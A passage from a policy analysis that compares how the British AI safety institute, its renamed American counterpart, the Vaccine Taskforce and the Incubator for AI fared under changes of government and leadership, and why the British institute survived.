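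American law could also conflict with British law. If the United States banned the export of a model, as it did in June, and Britain required the developer to submit it for testing, the company would have to break one country's law. An American company would almost certainly obey its own government. It might then pay a British fine or leave the British market, but the model would still not be tested.

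A legal duty could also produce worse tests. Anthropic says its work with the institutes has included unprotected models, internal documents and daily conversations between technical teams. Parliament could require a company to provide a model, but it would struggle to define helpfulness in a statute. A company forced to cooperate might provide the minimum and have its lawyers check every reply. Testers would then be back to the shallow access that the critic suspected in 2024.

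This objection is weaker than it looks, because legal powers and good working relations can coexist. Bank supervisors can legally demand information and still talk to the banks every day. A power that the institute seldom used could strengthen its position without replacing cooperation. The objection applies better to a government that relies on compulsion alone.

Narayan regained access by persuading an administration that had repeatedly dismissed binding safety rules for AI developers. A British law aimed at American companies could also have made that conversation harder. The next day he was due to argue in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, so ministers seem to have thought they could press for tougher rules and keep Washington's cooperation. The clause they tabled that month, on inspecting AI companies and testing their systems, would be a harder test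 of that belief.

A law would probably help when companies refuse access for their own convenience, but do little when the American government has asked them to refuse. Only an agreement with that government could address the second problem, and a later president could abandon it.

### Depending less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also develop work that does not require special access. For example, it could help British firms that check AI systems, or research how to verify what AI agents have done. They think Britain could act as an "honest broker" because it is neither the United States nor China. They accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate for some of this work.

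Open models offer another partial substitute, because no company or government can withdraw one after people have downloaded it. AISI found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

An institute with no early access could therefore still study many dangerous abilities, but several months later. That delay would be a serious drawback because the length of cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling in under five months. Studying open models would also teach the institute little about the safeguards on a closed one. It would still need the company's help to test those thoroughly before launch.

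## Which features explain the continuity: the US institute and other British units compared

In January 2025, six months after the British election, Donald Trump returned to the White House and withdrew Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, which the American institute existed to carry out. Trump's government kept the institute but has renamed it twice and struggled to find a lasting director. The British institute kept its leaders through its own change of government and now has about eight times as much money as the American one.

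The two countries differ in so many ways that we also need to compare the institute with other British units. Ministers dissolved the Vaccine Taskforce, the model for the original AI taskforce, although it was one of the most admired parts of the government. The Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for public services, moved to a new ministry after the 2024 election and kept growing.

### The American institute under Trump

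Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had close ties to Biden. She had been his special assistant for economic policy (NIST, 2024) and had helped write his AI order (Whitford, 2025). She left on 5 February 2025, 16 days after Trump's inauguration. Insurance Journal (2025) credits her with the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

Two weeks later, Axios and Bloomberg reported planned layoffs at NIST, the institute's parent agency. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, called the institute "effectively done for". The institute was vulnerable because it was only about a year old, and American federal employees have less protection against dismissal in their first year or two. The institute survived, but it is unclear how many of its staff lost their jobs.

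In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" four months after Peter Kyle had done so in London. Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the task of working with American developers. By March 2026 it was looking for more AI specialists (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*), so the government had not let it decline.

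The company agreements lasted better than the leadership. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had built on its earlier partnerships, presumably including those with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The institute therefore had agreements with at least five companies, up from the two that Kelly had announced.

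Finding a director proved harder. In April 2026 the commerce department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department decided to appoint Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Fall resigned in July, after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). These changes all happened under one president, so a change of government cannot have directly caused them.

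The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the institute. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the institute in about April. In October the White House planned to bring in three of the institute's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the commerce department.

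By then the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), the whole federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, although some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate. The new name therefore had little to do with the institute's own work.

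ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives the institute's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The story describes the US institute as "tiny" but gives no headcount. As a rough estimate, if each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The number could be higher if other agencies lend it staff.

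The US institute seems to have continued publishing some research, although the Associated Press reported that it had stopped and that members of Congress began asking why in August. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. But all the models NIST has named in its list since the institute's name changed in 2025 are Chinese. The British institute has published critical findings on named models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the public may now learn more about American models from the British institute than from the American one.

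### The two institutes compared

The table shows what happened to each institute after its first change of government, which came in July 2024 for the British institute and January 2025 for the American one.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| People | Chair, director and chief technology officer all stayed for at least a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2026 | Director left after 16 days; acting head since July 2026; perhaps 40 staff or fewer (estimate) |
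| Programmes | Testing, alignment, control and societal research continued; criminal misuse added | Testing and guidance continued; published model assessments mostly concern Chinese models |
| Mandate | Bias and privacy dropped; loss of human control kept | National security risks, foreign AI systems and American competitiveness |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Access to company models | Voluntary; brief break in September 2026 | Voluntary; earlier agreements renegotiated and at least three added |

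The British and American institutes both still exist and still test unreleased models by agreement with the companies, though neither has "safety" in its name any more. The features of British government don't explain mere survival well, since the American institute survived without most of them. They might explain why the British institute kept more of its people and money.

The mandates also moved in a similar direction, though the American one moved further. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the institute to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cyber attacks, biology and chemical weapons as examples. The examples do not include loss of human control, which was the main subject of the British institute's November letter to Andy Burnham.

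The American institute must also represent US interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The British institute has no equivalent task. The American institute's task could make the partnership awkward if Parliament passes the clause that would let British officials inspect American AI companies.

The budgets are harder to interpret. The American institute may always have been much smaller, so a low budget in 2026 does not prove that Trump cut it.

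### How the Vaccine Taskforce ended

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, proposed the Vaccine Taskforce in March 2020 because he worried that the health ministry had too much else to do. The taskforce's legal form closely resembled the AI institute's. *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2025), written by a senior official who had helped to create the taskforce, describes it as a temporary unit in the business ministry that "was not independent" of government. It reported to ministers and had to produce a full business case for each investment.

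Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired the taskforce from May to December 2020. Clive Dix, her deputy, succeeded her. Britain approved its first Covid vaccine that December and began vaccinating people before any other European country.

On 16 June 2022 the health secretary, Sajid Javid, announced that the taskforce would close. Markson (2022), in *Vaccine Taskforce to become part of UK Health Security Agency*, describes where its work went:

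- Buying and supplying vaccines went to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which protects the public from infectious disease and other threats. Ministers said this would be a "permanent function".
- Building up vaccine manufacturing in Britain went to the Office for Life Sciences, a unit that two ministries shared.

Ministers promised to keep the taskforce's "innovative approaches, skills and operating model", and its staff were to join a new directorate in UKHSA. The Conservatives closed the taskforce they had created, and Boris Johnson was still prime minister when Javid made the announcement.

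Its former leaders thought the promise had failed almost immediately. In November 2022, a month after the planned transfer, Bingham told MPs that there had been "no expert or leader" to coordinate the work, according to The National (2022). She thought Britain was only "marginally better" placed to face a new pandemic. The Independent reported that she accused the government of "dismantling" the systems she had set up.

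Dix went further in January 2024, telling MPs of "a complete demise" of the work on preparing for the next pandemic (Sample, 2024, *UK less prepared for pandemic than pre-Covid, former vaccine chief warns*). He also gave them an unpublished report that the taskforce had sent to ministers in December 2020. The report called for a permanent system for developing, making and supplying vaccines quickly, according to Wise (2024). Ministers had therefore known of this recommendation for 18 months before the closure.

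The UK Health Security Agency (2025) gave a different account in its closing statement to the official Covid inquiry, saying that it now "brings together expertise" from the taskforce and three other bodies. Both sides had a stake in their accounts, since Bingham and Dix were judging what others had done with their achievement and UKHSA was describing its own performance.

Evidence about factories given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) supports parts of both accounts. The government had allocated about £205 million to a vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire, which never made a Covid vaccine. The company running it sold the site in April 2022, and by January 2025 the buyer had mothballed it. Britain had kept no right to use the site in an emergency.

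But Alexandra Jones told the inquiry that £80 million from the sale had gone into other manufacturing projects. Centres in Braintree and Darlington, which had received money through the taskforce, were still operating. Dix therefore overstated the loss when he said the activities were "literally gone". His and Bingham's complaint about leadership is more convincing, because the government had divided the work among several bodies without putting one expert in charge.

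The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, published her findings on vaccines in 2026. *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (Hallett) praised the taskforce's "excellent work" and recommended a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee preparations. Hallett wanted Britain to be able to create specialist taskforces quickly again in a future pandemic, so she did not treat the closure of a temporary unit as a mistake in itself. She was concerned that the underlying ability might "wither".

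### The Incubator for AI

The Incubator for AI is a close comparison for the institute because Rishi Sunak's government launched both in November 2023. The incubator started in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street with 30 staff. After the 2024 election, Labour moved it and the government's main digital teams to DSIT, which was the institute's ministry at the time.

The AI unit had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff by the start of September 2024, according to Trendall (2024), *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*. The target was 70. The previous government had announced plans to more than double the workforce, and two months after the election a Labour minister called 70 the "agreed" figure. Some of the 13 extra people had probably joined under the Conservatives, so the target is better evidence of Labour's intentions than the growth is.

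Burnham moved the incubator again in July 2026, to the culture ministry, its third home in less than three years. The 2024 figures cannot show whether it kept growing after its first few months under Labour.

### Eight possible causes

Eight features of the institute could plausibly have protected it. A feature is not enough by itself if another unit had it and still broke up, and it is not essential if another unit lasted without it. It might still have helped in either case.

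| Feature | British institute | American institute | Vaccine Taskforce | Incubator for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career official in charge day to day | Yes, in 2024 | No; director came from Biden's staff | Yes, by 2022 | Probably |
| Specialists on fixed terms | Yes | Unclear | Yes, at the top | Unclear |
| Non-party chair | Yes | No | Yes, an investor and then a scientist | None known |
| Support from both main parties | Yes | Doubtful | Widely admired | Yes, in practice |
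| Ties to security services | Close | Close | Not central | None known |
| Modest budget | Yes | Yes, much smaller | No; it bought vaccines | Probably |
| Place inside a ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the election |
| No regulatory powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happened | Lasted, with most leaders in place at first | Lasted, with upheaval at the top | Closed and divided | Moved and grew |

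### Officials, contracts and the chair

A permanent civil service protects a unit by keeping most of its staff in place after an election. The cases of Ollie Ilott and Elizabeth Kelly support this explanation. Both had worked closely with the head of government who created their institute, but Ilott was a career official and stayed for another year under Labour, while Kelly left almost immediately. Her departure may have been voluntary, since she had helped write an order and might not have wanted to work for the president who withdrew it.

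The Vaccine Taskforce counts against this explanation, because it shows that rules protecting officials' jobs do not keep a team and its leadership together. The taskforce had career officials, and its staff were supposed to move to UKHSA together, but Bingham complained that no expert leader went with the work.

Fixed-term contracts could also protect a unit, because they can outlast the minister who was in office when they began. But the unit then depends on later ministers and managers to renew them.

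The Vaccine Taskforce shows how short terms can weaken a unit. Bingham served for about seven months, and neither she nor Dix led the taskforce when it closed, so nobody from outside government with their standing was in post to oppose the plan. The incubator was recruiting towards a permanent headcount, which shows that a unit can grow through an election without relying on fixed terms. For the institute, fixed-term contracts probably matter more for attracting researchers than for protecting it from ministers.

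A non-party chair gives new ministers less reason to suspect the unit of loyalty to their opponents. Ian Hogarth had no role in the Conservative Party, and Labour kept him. Kelly is again the obvious contrast. Two later events make the explanation look weaker:

- Collin Burns was a researcher who had worked for AI companies, and the commerce department dropped him within days. A technical background does not protect a director from a change of mind by ministers, or by their American equivalents.
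- Labour made Henry de Zoete the institute's director in 2026 despite his years of working for Conservatives, so a political past does not always stop a new government from trusting someone.

Hogarth probably did make the first handover easier, and keeping him cost Labour little.

### Party support, security ties and money

Support from both main parties is the simplest explanation for the institute's survival in 2024. The Conservatives had founded it and Labour had promised to keep it, so officials did not have to persuade the new ministers. The incubator fits this explanation too. By contrast, Trump withdrew the order behind the US institute within days of taking office, and its director left soon afterwards.

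The Vaccine Taskforce had more admirers than the institute has ever had, but the party that created it also closed it. Ministers appear to have thought its emergency was over. Praise for a unit's past work may do little to protect it once ministers think they no longer need the unit. The institute's work, by contrast, has never had an obvious end point, because AI companies keep releasing models with new abilities.

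The American institute suggests that a testing body can also survive when neither side is very attached to it. Trump's officials had no attachment to Biden's institute, but they kept it because they wanted to know what Chinese models could do and which American ones were dangerous, and it could test both.

Ties to the security services help for a similar reason. Intelligence and defence officials use the institute's findings, have influence with ministers of every party and can argue for its budget in private. The British institute has had an adviser and an interim director from GCHQ. In both countries, work on cyber attacks and weapons survived the institute's change of name better than work on social harms did. The American institute's new company agreements have "national security testing" in their title.

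The incubator kept growing without any known ties of this kind, so units do not need them. Such ties can also make a testing body less independent. Cairncross, one of the two White House officials who now help manage the American institute, leads the office that asked companies in September to hold back models from Britain. Some critics told the Associated Press that White House control could lead officials to alter or suppress the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought it might bring the institute more prominence and money.

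A small budget could protect a unit because cutting it would save little. Labour shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer but kept the institute, which cost far less. But ministers reportedly also considered scrapping the San Francisco office, so small projects are not automatically safe.

The American figures also count against this explanation. The US institute's leadership changed repeatedly despite its $10 million budget, and a budget of that size leaves few staff to continue the work when someone leaves. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. An institute needs enough staff and computing power to produce results that ministers would not want to lose, so £66 million may protect the British institute better than a smaller sum would.

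### A ministry's protection and the lack of legal powers

A unit inside a ministry has a minister to speak for it, and colleagues who handle its contracts, pay and legal advice. When Burnham abolished DSIT, the institute could simply move to the Cabinet Office. The incubator has made a similar move twice. This flexibility reduces the damage a reorganisation does to a unit that ministers want.

The Vaccine Taskforce was just as easy to move, and Javid used that flexibility to close it. Jones wrote that its structure changed "as circumstances demanded". Such flexibility helps a team during an emergency but doesn't protect it from a minister who thinks something else is now needed. The American institute also sat inside a ministry, and Lutnick needed only to invite two White House officials to give them a share in running it.

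The British and American institutes both moved closer to the head of government in 2026, apparently for similar reasons. Their work had become important enough that the prime minister and the White House wanted it nearby. This can bring influence and money, but it also makes each institute more dependent on one leader's interest in AI. If a future prime minister had little interest in AI, the British institute would be much more exposed than it would be in a junior minister's department.

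The institute's lack of regulatory powers may have spared it a fight with the industry. Companies have little reason to campaign for its closure, and OpenAI has asked for more support for its American counterpart. A regulator might have made enemies who would have lobbied a new government against it.

This is plausible, but the four cases cannot test it properly because none of the units had regulatory powers, including the Vaccine Taskforce, which closed, and the incubator, which grew. A better test would be a unit with both the institute's expertise and the power to block a model, but neither country has created one.

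### The objection that Labour wanted the institute

Labour had already promised to keep the institute, so its structure may have had nothing to do with its survival. No contract, chair or civil service rule would have prevented Peter Kyle from closing it quickly.

This objection is largely right. Nothing in 2024 tested whether the institute could survive a minister who wanted to get rid of it. Later events tested it a little harder. In 2025 Kyle wanted to reassure Washington, and in 2026 Burnham arrived with other priorities and abolished the institute's ministry. The institute kept most of its work both times. But Kyle still valued it, and Burnham soon made it part of his own plans, so these events tested at most whether it could survive when the government's attention was divided.

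The objection does not explain why Labour wanted the institute but was willing to drop other Conservative projects, such as the supercomputer. Labour may have liked the institute partly because of how Sunak had set it up, with a chair from outside politics, career officials in charge and staff whom AI companies took seriously. Matt Clifford, who had helped design it, then advised Labour to let it grow.

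If so, the structure worked by making support easier, and the two explanations are compatible. This is hard to prove, because Kyle never said publicly that Hogarth's independence or Ilott's status had influenced him. He talked about the danger of relying on companies' voluntary promises, and that concern might well have led Labour to keep even a worse-designed institute.

The American case is the closest available test of whether such an institute can survive a hostile new government, since Trump had campaigned against Biden's approach to AI and acted against it immediately. His officials changed the institute's name, purpose and eventually its leadership, but they kept it open and increased the number of companies it worked with. A British government that disliked its own institute might also prefer to redirect it, because closing it would mean losing the government's best source of information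 about dangerous models.

A prime minister could probably redirect the British institute faster than Trump did the American one, because its specialists' contracts are short and no Act protects its mandate. There are also limits to the comparison:

- The leading AI companies are mostly American, so Washington can learn about their models in other ways. A British government without the institute would have fewer alternatives.
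- Congress votes on agencies' money in more detail than Parliament does, and its members asked questions when the American institute stopped publishing some reports.
- Trump's officials wanted American technology to dominate and found a use for the institute in assessing Chinese competitors. A British government hostile to the institute might have no such use for it.

The fate of the Vaccine Taskforce suggests that the institute could also end even under a friendly minister, who could announce that its work had become permanent, divide its functions among larger bodies and promise to keep its skills. The loss might become clear only after its best researchers had left.

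### Why four cases cannot settle the causes

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of eight yes-or-no features, which can combine in 256 ways. Two features, a place inside government and the lack of regulatory powers, were the same in all four cases, so neither can explain why the results differed. Several others occurred together, so the comparison cannot show which of them, if any, was decisive. In 2024 the British institute had career officials, a non-party chair and support from both parties, while the American one entered 2025 without a similar chair or director and with doubtful support.

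The units also faced different threats. The two AI institutes faced a new governing party, the incubator faced one and then a reorganisation, and the Vaccine Taskforce faced the end of an emergency. A feature that helps with one of these may not help with another. For example, a career director helps when ministers change but cannot give a unit a new purpose.

Some of the eight causes may also be features the institute happened to have that did not help it survive. The list came from studying a body that had survived, and any long-lived unit has many such features. It omits other possible causes, such as luck, the skill of a few officials and the speed of progress in AI. That progress kept giving ministers new reasons to want the institute's advice, whichever party was in power.

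More cases would help, and some may soon be available. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and many of these bodies had British help. As those countries change governments, researchers could compare the institutes that keep their staff and budgets with those that do not. The most informative case would be an institute with British-style officials and contracts under a government that had promised to close it.
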